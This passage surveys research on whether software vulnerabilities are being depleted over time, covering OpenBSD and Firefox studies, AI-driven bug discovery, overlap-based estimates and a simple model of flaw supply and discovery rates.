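Two years later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, found the decline that Rescorla had missed. They studied flaws reported between 1998 and 2005 in OpenBSD, whose developers were known for their attention to security. Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already in the code when the period began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found about 68 percent of all the old flaws by the end.

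The results conflict less than they seem to. The decline in vulnerability reports for OpenBSD took six years to become statistically significant, and Rescorla had only about three years of data on FreeBSD and Red Hat. But he had nearly seven years of data on Windows and Solaris, so a lack of data can't fully explain the difference. Neither study could measure how hard people were searching for vulnerabilities, and reports about OpenBSD may have fallen partly because researchers lost interest in it.

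Later work is just as divided. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox data, and concluded that both had become more secure. *Software Security Economics* found no evidence that the rate of fixes was falling in Mozilla's software or in two Apache servers.

The 27-year-old flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD weakens the optimists' case. It was in the code for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied, and nobody reported it. Their 68 percent figure could cover only flaws that people could find with the methods of the time. A better method adds to the supply by making more flaws findable.

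The records for 2026 show no sign that old flaws are running out. Lbath and colleagues report that, in software where the age of flaws is known, people disclosed serious flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often from July to October as in 2025. Outside the Linux kernel, the age is known for only 2 or 3 percent of records. The increase doesn't show that the supply is endless, because faster searching would find more flaws at first whether the supply was large or small.

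Overlap between searchers would be better evidence of how many flaws exist. Suppose two teams search the same program independently and each finds 100 flaws. If 50 are the same, each team has probably found about half the flaws, so the total is around 200. If only one is the same, the total is nearer 10,000. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported the same PHP fault before October's patch, which may mean there are few flaws of that kind. But AI models may all tend to look in the same places, in which case the overlap would make the total seem smaller than it is.

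Even if the old flaws run out, programmers keep adding new ones. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) gives this as a reason not to read the OpenBSD decline as progress towards zero. Faghani's model also accounts for it, with the number of undiscovered flaws growing with new code and shrinking as people find flaws or remove old code.

Suppose a large program contains 10,000 undiscovered flaws. New code adds 100 a month, and people find 1 percent of the total each month, which is also 100, so the total stays the same. Then AI raises the monthly share to 10 percent. People find 1,000 flaws in the first month, about 350 a month a year later, and about 170 a month a year after that. Eventually they find 100 a month, as they did before the surge, but only 1,000 flaws remain undiscovered.

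So in this model the surge ends and leaves the software much safer. The rate of discovery then settles at the rate at which programmers add flaws, however good the search becomes. If AI-written code tripled that rate, people would keep finding 300 flaws a month for as long as the program was in use. If a team could fix only 200 a month, its backlog would grow every year.

Mozilla's developers are hopeful about old flaws, and called their post on the 271 Firefox fixes *The zero-days are numbered*. They are more cautious about new code. In a passage that a reader quotes under Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), they warn that software could become too complex for people to understand as AI does more of the programming, and that bugs could grow more complex faster than the ability to find them improves.

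Programmers can also lower the rate, as Google has done with Android by writing much of its new code in memory-safe languages. Memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20 percent in 2025, according to figures that Lbath and colleagues collected. Most of the benefit came from code that Google would have had to write anyway.
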